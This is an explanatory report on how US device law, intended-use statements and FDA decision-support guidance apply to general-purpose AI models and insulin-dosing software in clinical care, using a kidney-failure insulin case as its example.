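# Intended-use statements and competence boundaries for general-purpose AI models in clinical settings

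## Two ways of stating what a clinical AI system is for

An intended-use statement is a manufacturer's formal account of what a medical device is for. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and Britain use it to help decide whether a product counts as a medical device, what evidence its manufacturer must produce and what the manufacturer may claim in advertising. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, usually reach clinicians without one. Their developers publish usage policies, product descriptions and test scores instead, and doctors and nurses use the models for some of the same work that authorized devices do. Neither intended-use statements nor these other documents establish a system's competence boundary, the line between the cases it handles reliably and the cases it does not.

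### An insulin dose in kidney failure

Suppose a hospital doctor has to set an insulin infusion for a 70-year-old whose kidneys have failed. Kidneys clear much of the insulin a patient receives. When they fail, insulin stays in the blood longer, and a dose that suits another patient of the same age and weight can push glucose dangerously low. The doctor could use Glucommander, a dose calculator made by Glytec, or ask ChatGPT.

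The US Food and Drug Administration's public *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for Glucommander sets out the software's limits. Glucommander uses a patient's glucose readings, age, weight and height to recommend an intravenous dose of insulin, glucose or saline, or a set of injections under the skin, to bring the patient into a glucose range chosen by a physician. It is for adults and for children aged two to 17, and its users must be "qualified and trained medical personnel". It is not for patients with less than 48 hours to live, brain-dead donors whose organs are being preserved, people with a known insulin allergy, or children under two. If a patient is receiving more than 500 units of insulin an hour, the software classes this as extreme insulin resistance, flashes a warning and instructs the clinician to contact the attending provider before resuming.

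The summary does not mention kidney function. The 70-year-old is an adult who needs glucose control and meets none of the exclusions, so this patient appears to fall within the stated use. The instructions given to hospitals may be more specific. The algorithm may also work well enough without information about kidney function, since it uses repeated readings and would lower the next dose if glucose fell. The summary contains no data on whether it does.

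A competing product, Glooko's EndoTool IV Cloud 1.0, has much the same gap. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for it specifies that users must be trained professionals in inpatient care and that patients must be at least two years old and weigh at least 12 kilograms. It includes a detailed warning about low potassium, which insulin can lower further to a life-threatening level, but again nothing about kidneys.

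ChatGPT for Clinicians is a free version of ChatGPT for physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States. OpenAI's help article *ChatGPT for Clinicians* describes the product as support for "clinical work at the time of care", including evidence review, documentation and medical research. The common uses it lists include reviewing care pathways, reasoning through differentials (the candidate diagnoses for a patient) and drafting referral letters. Insulin dosing is not on the list, but nothing in the article rules it out. The article sets no age limit and names no disease or type of patient for which clinicians should avoid using the product. The only entry under "Unsupported features" is image generation.

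Both companies leave responsibility with the doctor. Glytec warns against basing any medical decision solely on its software, and OpenAI writes that clinicians "remain responsible for all care decisions" and should verify information independently. Such disclaimers do little to distinguish a device from a chatbot. The useful difference is that a doctor can use Glytec's statement to identify patients outside Glucommander's stated use, such as an 18-month-old, while the use OpenAI describes excludes no patients.

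### Devices, models and who answers for them

Roughly, a medical device is a product for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease that, unlike a drug, does not achieve its main purpose through chemical action or metabolism. Scalpels, pacemakers and some software are devices. A program may be one component of a machine, like the code inside an infusion pump, or it may be the whole device and run on ordinary computers. Regulators call the second kind software as a medical device. Glytec uses that term for Glucommander, which runs in the cloud and does not control a pump; a clinician reads its recommendation and gives the insulin by hand. Its algorithm consists of fixed rules, so the same inputs always produce the same dose.

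US law distinguishes a device's intended use from its indications for use. The intended use is the device's general purpose, as shown by the objective intent of those responsible for its labeling. The indications for use are the condition the device addresses and the patients it is for. Labeling covers the label and all written material that accompanies the device, including instructions, contraindications and warnings. A clinician's use of an authorized device outside its indications is called off-label use.

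The company that answers for all this is the manufacturer. In its clearance letter for Glucommander, dated May 27, the FDA (2026) told Glytec that it must register and list the device, keep the labeling truthful, report adverse events and run a quality management system. A major change in intended use requires a new submission. The agency had cleared the product through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on the market, here an earlier version of Glucommander. (The regulation that covers this insulin calculator bears the name "Predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", so the legal category is not much of a guide to what the thing does.)

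A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task and was not built for one medical use. The ones relevant here are mostly large language models, which generate text in reply to text. The same model can draft a discharge letter, write a computer program and propose an insulin rate. If the doctor asks again about the insulin rate, the model may word its proposal differently or propose something else. This variability is one reason regulators find such systems hard to assess. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA has authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that uses generative AI, and commercial chatbots are currently outside its purview.

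Several parties share what Glytec does alone. The provider develops the model and offers it to others. The deployer is the hospital, clinic or software company that puts the model to use in care. The clinician asks the question and treats the patient. When a hospital buys the enterprise product described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare*, OpenAI is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The hospital's administrators decide which staff get the clinical search function, and they can connect the product to Epic, an electronic record system, so that authorized users can bring chart information into a conversation. An individual doctor can sign up for ChatGPT for Clinicians without going through a hospital, even if the doctor's employer already pays for the enterprise version.

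Other companies build medical products on top of language models. The best known is OpenEvidence, which summarizes answers to clinical questions and links them to sources. It withdrew from the European Union in the spring of 2026. Doctors who use these products deal with a medical brand and reach the underlying model through the company behind that brand.

### Purpose, permission and performance

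People often conflate three questions about a model: whether it is approved for clinical work, good enough for it, and allowed in it. These questions have different answers, and different people are in a position to give them.

A device's purpose is a legal matter: the manufacturer states what the device is for, a regulator reviews it on that basis, and both can later compare the product with the statement. Glucommander has a purpose in this sense. A chatbot's product page may contain similar wording, but whether it carries the same legal weight depends on tests that differ between jurisdictions.

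Permission to use a model is contractual. The provider's usage policy and service agreement set out what customers may do with it, and a customer who breaks them can lose access. OpenAI, for example, tells users of ChatGPT for Clinicians not to enter protected health information (health data that identify a patient) unless a business associate agreement is in place. This is the contract under which a vendor handles such data for a US clinician or hospital. A doctor who pastes in the kidney patient's chart without one has broken a rule, but having the agreement does not determine whether the insulin dose the model gives is right or dangerous.

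Performance has to be measured, and a device with a formal purpose does not always come with that measurement. In the FDA's summary of Glucommander's 2026 clearance, "Not applicable" appears under "Clinical Studies". Glytec had changed the cybersecurity controls and added a plan for future modifications, and the agency accepted software and security testing as sufficient. Those tests show that the program meets its specification, but not how often its doses suit patients with failing kidneys. Evidence on that may exist elsewhere, but the clearance did not depend on it.

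A product made for medicine can also do worse at medicine than a general-purpose model. Researchers at NYU Langone, a New York health system, compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, both sold for clinical use, with the general-purpose models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general-purpose models performed better, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. Their lead may be overstated, because general-purpose models train on huge public datasets that include medical exams, and OpenAI created HealthBench, one of the tests. The study set off a heated dispute, and the medical journalist Simon Spichak raises the larger concern that there is little independent evidence on whether either type of product improves patient outcomes. Still, the comparison is enough to show that a product's stated purpose is not a reliable guide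 to its performance.

Separating a system's purpose from its performance gives two terms. An out-of-scope case lies outside the system's stated use, as the 18-month-old does for Glucommander. An out-of-competence case is one the system handles unreliably, whether or not it lies within the stated use. The kidney patient is in scope for Glucommander but may or may not be within its competence. ChatGPT's scope is so wide that competence is nearly the only question.

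### How much clinicians use these systems

The most reliable numbers come from usage records. On October 15, 2026, Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published a study in *JAMA* of 952,008 verified US clinicians who had used OpenEvidence since January 2024. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. The clinicians sent about 271 million queries in total. The average active user went from 18 queries a month to nearly 40, as Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026) reports, and nurse practitioners and physician assistants asked more than physicians did.

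Treatment and management accounted for 33.1% of physicians' queries, drug information for 14.1% and diagnosis for 13.9%. The insulin question is therefore more typical of these queries than a diagnostic puzzle would be. *OpenEvidence* (Jeannot, 2026) observes that most published evaluations test diagnosis and exam-style questions, which leaves reliability on treatment and dosing largely unknown.

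Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) recounts that many of the questions also fell outside the physician's own field, from 35% to 88% depending on the specialty, with emergency medicine the highest. This is partly an effect of the categories, since emergency physicians treat every organ and nearly everything they ask about belongs to some other specialty. Even the lowest figure is more than a third, though, and doctors are less likely to notice a wrong answer outside their own field. The study measured only use, not whether the answers were correct or what happened to patients, and three of its authors work for OpenEvidence.

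Only surveys are available for general-purpose chatbots. In a March 2026 survey of 1,165 physicians in seven countries, 92% used generative AI in clinical practice. ChatGPT was the most used, at 83%, followed by Gemini at 50% and OpenEvidence at 36%, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes*. The ChatGPT figure may include both the public product and the version for clinicians. Of those surveyed, 12% described AI's influence on their clinical decisions as significant and another 61% reported some influence. EMARKETER does not name the organization that ran the survey, which makes the sample hard to judge.

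Other surveys give lower or less clear numbers. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) is the source of the often repeated claim that 81% of US physicians use AI. That figure counts "awareness or use" and includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered, while 72% had brought at least one application into their own practice. The survey covered every kind of AI, from translation to billing codes. In the most common application, 39% used AI to summarize medical research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024.

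Companies that sell to doctors report heavy AI use, but their figures differ. Doximity, which runs a professional network for physicians, put daily AI use at 74% in March 2026. In August, *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains* (Hughes, 2026) cited another Doximity report in which just over 65% used AI daily or weekly. The weekly figure should be larger because it includes daily users, so the reports must have asked different questions or different people. Wolters Kluwer, which publishes UpToDate, reports in *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* that 52% of doctors and 44% of nurses use generative AI every day. These figures suggest that most US physicians now use some AI at work and that a large share consult a language model about patient care, though the exact share is uncertain.

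### Notices during use

A doctor in the middle of a shift is unlikely to read a help page before asking about insulin. Glucommander's alert at 500 units an hour appears when the doctor needs it. The alert is a runtime notice, a message during use that a particular case is outside the system's scope or competence. It comes with a deferral, which means the software stops and passes the case to a human. Glytec could build the alert because it depends on one number crossing a threshold. A language model receives free text, and the word "dialysis" in a long message gives it no comparable threshold to check.

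Can a general-purpose model detect, while a clinician is using it, that a case is outside its stated use or beyond its competence? If so, should it alert the clinician, and how?

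## Intended use and indications for use in United States device law

Whether US law treats a product as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. Liquid silicone, for example, is an industrial material outside the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) authority, but the government prosecuted a clinic operator for injecting it to enlarge patients' buttocks and breasts. According to the FDA, the evidence of intended use included patients' testimony about what the operator had promised them. A general-purpose model is harder to classify because the same customer may use it for both medical and nonmedical work.

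### How the FDA establishes intended use

Section 801.4 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Meaning of intended uses*, defines intended use by the company's "objective intent". The FDA or a court infers this intent from outward evidence, regardless of what the company privately had in mind. The evidence can be what the company writes or says in labeling, advertising and conversation, the product's design or composition, or the circumstances in which the company distributes it.

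When the FDA adopted the current wording in 2021, it gave examples of facts that bear on a device's intended use. A name such as "CardioCalm" implies a use on the heart. A stent sold for use outside the blood vessels, but with a coating clinically known to change calcification inside them, suggests that its maker intends it for use in blood vessels. Such facts are relevant but not necessarily decisive.

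In a 1992 case about surgeons' gloves stored in a rodent-infested building, the court relied on circumstances to hold that the gloves were devices. The manufacturer argued that it had not meant them for medical procedures. But its only customer, the US government, bought gloves solely for medical use, and the cornstarch stored with the gloves was a type used only with medical gloves.

Some companies and trade groups argue that only promotional claims should count as evidence of intended use. The Supreme Court left that question open in a 2000 tobacco case, though four dissenting justices sided with the FDA. Lower courts have mostly considered all relevant evidence. The FDA concedes in the preamble to its rule *Regulations Regarding “Intended Uses”* (2021) that claims may matter more when a product has no physiological effect. One court treated honey as a drug because the seller had called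 it a panacea.

Unlike a synthetic drug, a chatbot affects the body only when somebody acts on its text. In a dispute over a general-purpose model, the provider's own statements would therefore probably count heavily as evidence of intended use, including product pages, help articles and what its sales staff tell hospitals.

### Disclaimers and the WHOOP letter

A company may not be able to stay outside device law just by choosing its words carefully. Its statements are evidence of intended use, but courts have rejected such statements when other evidence contradicted them. In 1985 a federal appeals court found that products labeled "incense" and "not for drug use" were drugs, because the overall circumstances showed that the vendor meant them as cocaine substitutes. In a later case, a website sold steroids and the active ingredients of Viagra and Cialis "for research only". The judge told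 the jury that it was not bound by the seller's statements if other evidence conflicted with them, and the jury convicted on every count. A provider that tells doctors to verify its chatbot's answers is doing something much milder than these sellers, who were plainly evading the law.

WHOOP, which makes a fitness wristband, is a closer comparison. In July 2025 the FDA sent the company a warning letter about Blood Pressure Insights, a feature that estimated a wearer's daily blood pressure. WHOOP presented it as a wellness feature and told users it was not for medical purposes. The FDA treated the function itself as evidence of intent, because estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high and low blood pressure. The disclaimer therefore did not take the feature out of device law.

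In January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance on general wellness products, the low-risk products on which it does not enforce device requirements. The guidance now covers noninvasive wearables that estimate blood pressure, provided that the company intends the numbers only for wellness and does not use them to guide diagnosis or treatment. Companies may claim that wellness software sustains or improves health if they refer to no specific disease, according to Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026).

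The change gives a wristband like WHOOP's an easier path to market, but it does little for a chatbot that doctors ask about insulin, because those questions are about disease. Section 801.4, the rule on evidence of intended use, still had its 2021 wording in July 2026, so a disclaimer remains one piece of evidence, which a product's function can outweigh. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that the FDA's approach to AI tools that do count as devices had not changed.

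### What a provider knows about its users

Section 801.4 used to end with a sentence requiring a company that knew of an unapproved use of its device to supply labeling for that use. This alarmed manufacturers because, read literally, it could impose new legal duties on a company just for finding out what doctors did with its product. The FDA proposed deleting the sentence in 2015, but its 2017 final rule kept a version of the duty, tied to the "totality of the evidence". Industry groups petitioned against the rule, and the agency delayed it repeatedly before withdrawing it.

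The rule that took effect on September 1, 2021 dropped the sentence and added a proviso. Under the proviso, a firm is not considered to intend an unapproved new use of a legally marketed device "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers use it that way. One commenter asked the FDA to remove "solely" because it implies that such knowledge still counts in combination with other evidence. The FDA kept the word because it intended that meaning.

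The proviso does not protect OpenAI, which knows that doctors consult ChatGPT. It covers only devices that the FDA has approved, cleared, otherwise authorized or exempted from premarket notification, and ChatGPT has no such status. A footnote to the rule excludes products "not already legally marketed as medical products for at least one use". If Glytec learns that hospitals use Glucommander in ways it never proposed, that knowledge alone does not create a new intended use. OpenAI has no equivalent protection, although the FDA regulates its product far less.

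This does not make ChatGPT a device. Without the proviso, knowledge is only one piece of evidence, to which the FDA has assigned no fixed weight. Beyond any such knowledge, OpenAI's description of ChatGPT for Clinicians is a claim about clinical use in the ordinary sense of section 801.4. A provider in this position would probably do better to rely on the statutory exclusion for some decision-support software than to deny any medical intent.

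When a firm sends clinicians extra safety information to reduce the risks of an unapproved use of an approved drug, the FDA does not count it as evidence that the firm intends that use. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot's warning about insulin in kidney failure, though a provider might worry that warning doctors about a dangerous use would look like proof that it intended the use.

Intended uses can also change further down the supply chain. Under section 801.4, a distributor or seller that intends a product for uses its supplier did not intend must provide labeling for those uses. By the same logic, a software company that licensed a general-purpose model and sold it to hospitals as an insulin adviser would be responsible for that use, regardless of the original provider's usage policy.

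### Indications, contraindications and warnings

An indication for use is narrower than the intended use and is supposed to be based on evidence. According to FDA's *Device Labeling Guidance #G91-1 (Blue Book Memo)* (1991), written for agency reviewers, an indication identifies a population in which valid scientific evidence has shown that the device produces clinically significant results in a significant portion of patients without unreasonable risk.

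A contraindication is a situation in which nobody should use the device, because the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit. Manufacturers should list known hazards here, not theoretical ones, and write "None known" if there are none. A warning requires only reasonable evidence that links the device to a serious hazard, not proof that the device causes it. A warning is also appropriate when doctors commonly use a device for a condition without valid evidence that it works, if that use carries a serious risk. When evidence is missing for a group of patients, such as pregnant women or young children, the guidance calls for a precaution stating that safety and effectiveness "have not been established" for that group.

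These thresholds affect how a doctor should read a label. The exclusions in the FDA's summary of Glucommander do not include kidney failure. Under the 1991 guidance, this omission may mean only that nobody has demonstrated harm in patients with kidney failure, not that the device has been shown to be safe for them. If there is no evidence for these patients, the precautions section of the full labeling is the natural place to say so.

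The guidance is not binding, and the FDA wrote it mainly for high-risk devices that need full premarket approval. According to the guidance, a submission through the 510(k) route, which Glucommander took, normally needs only enough proposed labeling to describe the intended use, and clearance does not mean the FDA has approved that labeling. The FDA may therefore have scrutinized a cleared device's warnings less than a doctor would assume.

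The same document advises against disclaimers about a device's safety and effectiveness for its intended use. Manufacturers may instead give an objective account of clinical experience, so that practitioners know not to expect perfect results. A notice that an AI system can make mistakes is close to such a disclaimer if it includes no figures and no description of the cases the system gets wrong.

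### Directions for use and off-label practice

Labeling must also explain how to use the device. For products that laypeople use on their own, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical devices; adequate directions for use* (section 801.5) requires directions that let them use the device safely for every intended purpose, including those in the company's advertising and those for which people commonly use the device. Directions may be inadequate if they omit the usual amounts for people of different ages and physical conditions, or the frequency, duration, timing or route of use.

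Some devices are unsafe without a licensed practitioner's supervision, so no directions for lay users would be adequate. *Prescription devices* (2024), section 801.109 of the Code of Federal Regulations, exempts these devices from the requirement to provide lay directions if the company sells them only to practitioners or on their order. The exemption also requires the label to carry "Rx only" or an equivalent statement. For every purpose the company advertises, the labeling must give practitioners the indications, methods, frequency and duration of use, along with relevant hazards, contraindications, side effects and precautions. It must also include the date of its latest revision. The company can omit from the package information that practitioners commonly know.

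Probably no one could write such directions for a general-purpose chatbot, whose users ask about nearly every disease and drug. A provider that wanted to comply would first have to narrow the product's intended use.

The FDA generally does not interfere when a health care provider, exercising professional judgment, uses a legally marketed product for an unapproved purpose in an individual patient. Congress has written this position into statute for devices. A doctor may therefore decide to use Glucommander for an 18-month-old, who is below its minimum age. That decision does not allow Glytec, the manufacturer, to advertise Glucommander for infants, because the advertising would be evidence of a new intended use that needs its own clearance.

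Asking ChatGPT for the infant's dose is not off-label use in this sense, because ChatGPT has no authorized use to depart from. A doctor who uses a product off-label starts with one that has met the legal requirements for at least one use and has labeling that describes the limits of that use. A chatbot has met no such requirements and has no such labeling, and the legal tolerance for off-label use is not evidence that relying on a chatbot is equally safe.

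### Requiring a warning about an unproposed use

A manufacturer can propose a narrow use for a device that doctors are expected to use more widely. Congress addressed this in section 513(i)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, codified in *Classification of devices intended for human use*. In a 510(k) review, the FDA must determine the intended use from the manufacturer's proposed labeling, but it can require the labeling to include a statement about a use the manufacturer left out. To do so, the agency's head of device regulation must consult the manufacturer and find in writing that people are reasonably likely to use the device that way and that this use could cause harm.

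The provision originally had an expiry date, which Congress removed in 2002. The agency revised its staff guidance, *Determination of Intended Use for 510(k) Devices*, to reflect the change. The Gray Sheet's *FDA To Complete 510(k) Review Before Addressing Off-Label Use Concerns* reports that the guidance also requires reviewers to finish assessing a device for its proposed use before they consider concerns about other uses.

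This power would suit an insulin calculator that a company proposed only for adults but that children's wards were likely to adopt. It suits the 70-year-old with kidney failure less well, because that patient already appears to be within Glucommander's stated use and the doubt is about performance. The FDA can use the power only when it reviews a submission, so it cannot use it on a chatbot whose provider never files a 510(k), however likely and dangerous a particular use may be.

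### UpDoc

UpDoc's clearance shows how a company can fit a conversational product into these rules. The app helps people with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin between appointments. The FDA (2025) cleared it on December 23, 2025 (K253281), as substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin-dosing system made by Hygieia.

According to the FDA's decision summary, UpDoc is prescription-only and indicated for patients aged 18 or older with diagnosed type 2 diabetes, and people with type 1 diabetes should not use it. Patients type or speak their glucose readings, meals, symptoms and insulin doses into a mobile app. Trained health care providers write each patient's treatment plan in a separate web portal.

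That plan contains most of the medical decisions. The clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets, the rule for adjusting the dose and the response to high or low readings. UpDoc's cloud software calculates each instruction from those settings. Unless the clinician specifies otherwise, a single adjustment cannot exceed 20%. The software can raise a dose at most once every three to ten days, depending on the insulin. It can lower a dose daily, but repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician.

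Type 1 diabetes is the only exclusion in UpDoc's decision summary, so a person with type 2 diabetes and failing kidneys could be within its indications too. Unlike Glucommander, UpDoc takes its limits for this patient from a clinician who knows the patient and can set a lower maximum dose. The device's suitability therefore depends heavily on how well that clinician has written the plan.

UpDoc treats symptoms more strictly and does not interpret them. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan covers, the software may change the dose, or it may lock and tell the patient to seek medical attention. If the plan does not cover the symptom, the software always locks and gives that instruction. This combines a runtime notice with deferral. The software does not have to judge its own competence, but it does have to register that the patient has mentioned a symptom, which is less certain in conversation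 than on a form with checkboxes.

The FDA's summary has the words "Not applicable" under "Clinical Studies", as does its summary for Glucommander. The company's summary, published with the clearance letter, reads "No clinical testing was performed." The FDA relied on software documentation, usability studies with patients and clinicians, and the comparison with d-Nav.

In a Stanford randomized trial published in 2023, voice-based conversational AI for insulin management improved glucose control and adherence and helped patients reach the right dose sooner, according to Digital Health Insights. But the trial ended before the company existed, and the cleared product may differ from the system the researchers tested.

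The clearance also covers a predetermined change control plan, which lists modifications the company may make later without a new submission. The FDA's summary gives the number of categories as six but lists five, and the company's version also has five. UpDoc may adjust default values, add newly approved insulins, extend its dosing features to carbohydrate counting and sliding scales, change the interface, and accept data from new sources. Every change must preserve deterministic dosing logic (fixed rules, as in Glucommander) and pass all the planned software tests. The company must also notify users and update the labeling. If it makes a major change in intended use that the plan doesn't cover, it can't legally sell the altered device without a new 510(k).

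### Whether UpDoc counts as generative AI

The FDA's summary refers to a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)" and a separate "Clinical Service", but does not mention a language model or describe the technology behind the conversation. On June 25, 2026, six months after the clearance, UpDoc (2026) announced that it had the first FDA-cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models". McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) attributes the description "first" to the company.

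Yet MedTech Dive later reported, citing a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, that no authorized device uses generative AI. The same article quotes UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, and describes the company's product as agentic AI, but does not mention the apparent contradiction.

On the day of the announcement, Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) raised the possibility that UpDoc had a second clearance that was not yet public. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, and its article is more tentative than the headline. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, instead ties the announcement to the December clearance. It reports that a locked, deterministic algorithm sets the dose and the language model handles only the conversation.

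If Steptoe is right, the two statements are probably compatible. The department may count a device as generative only when generative AI performs the medical function that the FDA cleared. UpDoc's medical function is calculating a dose, which it does with fixed rules. But the spokesperson did not give this definition, and the public documents do not establish whether FDA reviewers examined a language model. The documents show that the FDA cleared an insulin calculator with a voice and chat interface, and that the manufacturer says language models run the interface, which is a narrower claim than the one in the press release.

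Because the language model does not set the dose, Innolitics observes, the main worry is that it will extract the wrong facts, not that it will invent a dose. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the software records a glucose reading of 150, the algorithm will calculate correctly from the wrong number. Press coverage in 2024 reported that UpDoc used several models, including GPT-4 and Google's MedLM, but the public FDA record does not identify a model, version or validation method. The change control plan does not list replacing the language model among its changes.

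### Labeling for AI-enabled devices

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, published in January 2025, recommends that manufacturers state in the labeling that a device contains AI and explain what the AI contributes to the intended use. The labeling would also describe the model's inputs and outputs, development and test data, measured performance and known limitations. The draft suggests a model card, a short structured summary of an AI model, as one way to present this information, and includes an example.

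For UpDoc, such a card could report how often the conversation service records a glucose value or symptom incorrectly, and whether accents or background noise make errors more common. A clinician could use those figures to decide which patients should type their readings.

The recommendations do not bind manufacturers and would not do so even if finalized. It is not clear whether the FDA has finalized the draft. The agency is separately preparing guidance on generative AI in devices and requested comments on that topic in an August 2026 discussion paper. Model cards in device labeling would cover only products that the FDA regulates as devices, so the provider of a general-purpose chatbot would have no duty under this guidance to publish one.

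## Decision-support software that the FDA does not treat as a device

In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress excluded some software that advises doctors from the definition of a device. A company can openly sell such software to clinicians for help with diagnosis and treatment, without submitting it to the FDA, if the software meets four criteria. General-purpose models have the most trouble with the fourth, which is that clinicians can check the basis of the advice for themselves.

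### The four criteria

Software must meet all the criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to not be treated as a device. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency reads these criteria and is the source of the examples below.

| Criterion | Software that meets it | Software that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body | Uses laboratory glucose results and a prediabetes diagnosis to list possible next steps | Checks a continuous glucose monitor every 30 minutes and alerts the clinician to low glucose |
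| 2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines | Matches a patient's diagnosis to current treatment guidelines | Suggests a diagnosis from information that nobody can trace to well-understood, accepted sources |
| 3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | Gives a clinician a prioritized list of treatments for atrial fibrillation | Calculates mealtime insulin doses for a patient to use |
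| 4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations and so not rely primarily on them | Lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient fits the guideline criteria for them | Ranks depression treatments without giving the full studies or identifying those closest to the patient |

Software can fail several criteria at once, and the glucose-monitor alert fails all four.

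Under the first criterion, how often a measurement is taken can determine whether software qualifies for the exclusion. A single laboratory glucose result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a monitor is a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two. Software that suggests intravenous fluids based on a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry can qualify, but software that uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate measurements to detect deterioration cannot.

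The third criterion covers only advice to professionals. Software that gives similar advice to patients or their caregivers is a device, although the FDA chooses not to regulate some of it under other policies. The government can also withdraw the exclusion from a particular function if it finds that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It must give notice and take comments before issuing that finding in a final order.

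These tests apply separately to each function of a product, and a doctor can use two functions of a chatbot within a minute. For the 70-year-old with kidney failure, a function that listed ways to manage glucose and linked each one to a guideline might well qualify. A function that proposed an intravenous insulin rate probably would not. Nurses usually check glucose about once an hour during an infusion, which is more like the hourly oxygen readings than the daily blood chemistry. An insulin rate is also a specific treatment instruction rather than a set of options.

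### From the 2022 guidance to the 2026 guidance

In its first final guidance on the exclusion, issued in September 2022, the FDA interpreted it narrowly. The agency's summary chart classified software that produces risk scores, probabilities of disease or time-critical outputs as a device. According to the National Law Review, the FDA also dropped a policy of enforcement discretion that it had proposed in an earlier draft, under which it would still consider a product a device but not enforce the requirements. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions with no basis in the statute.

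The FDA replaced the guidance on January 6, 2026. The biggest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Such software still fails the third criterion, because the FDA reads "recommendations" to exclude a specific output or directive. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements. Because this is an enforcement policy, a later FDA could withdraw it without an act of Congress.

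The FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", and its examples apply the term broadly. In one, software recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics, even though doctors often have more than one reasonable choice. In another, software suggests possible diagnoses and may narrow them to one "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable". Many chatbot answers to clinicians resemble these outputs.

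The FDA still counts urgency against software, but under a different criterion. In 2022 it did so under the third criterion. It now does so under the fourth, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice and is more prone to over-rely on it. The agency reissued the guidance on January 29 to delete leftover references to urgency under the third criterion. In a webinar that March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirmed on the FDA's behalf that urgency still counts under the fourth. Software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events can therefore benefit from the new enforcement policy, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, and an alarm for sepsis or stroke remains a device.

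The FDA also does not treat software as a device if it uses a radiologist's written findings to draft a summary for the patient's report, provided that a clinician reviews, revises and finalizes the summary. The summary may include a specific diagnosis based on guidelines, which would probably have made the software a device under the 2022 reading. Software that also analyzes or measures the image is still a device. Software that uses a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke to decide whether to start a particular drug is also a device, because that decision is urgent. A doctor who pastes the text of a scan report into a chatbot is therefore making a legally different request from one who uploads the scan.

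Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the revision as incremental. That is fair for emergency tools but understates the change for software that gives a single non-urgent recommendation.

### What developers should tell clinicians

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers provide the following information in the software or its labeling:

- the product's purpose, the professionals who should use it and the patients it is for
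- the patient information it needs, how to obtain that information, why it is relevant and what quality it must have
- a plain-language summary of the method behind the recommendations, such as expert opinion, a review of clinical studies or machine learning
- a description of the underlying data, so that clinicians can judge whether it represents their own patients
- the results of validation studies, including any groups of patients in whom performance is untested or highly variable
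- with each output, the relevant facts about the patient and anything unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected data

This is the closest thing in US law to an intended-use statement for software that is not a device. Developers may take a different approach if it still lets clinicians independently review the basis of the advice. The FDA also warns against information overload and suggests starting with the details that matter most to the decision.

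Some of this goes beyond a statement of purpose. The item on validation would show whether anyone has tested Glucommander in patients with failing kidneys, which is unclear from its public summary. The last item amounts to a runtime notice. In the FDA's example of software that lists treatments for kidney failure, the output indicates whether any expected information was missing from the patient's record, so a doctor would know, for instance, that the software had worked without a recent potassium result.

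The FDA's standard for disclosure is fairly high. In another example, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and its labeling states that the algorithm learned from 100,000 cases at 10 clinical sites. The agency still considers it a device because clinicians cannot tell what the software takes from the medical record, whether the developer kept the development and validation data independent, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

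But developers decide for themselves whether their software meets all four criteria. If a company concludes that it does, the company does not have to submit the software to the FDA, so the agency does not check the company's account of the software before clinicians rely on it.

### Whether a general-purpose model can meet the fourth criterion

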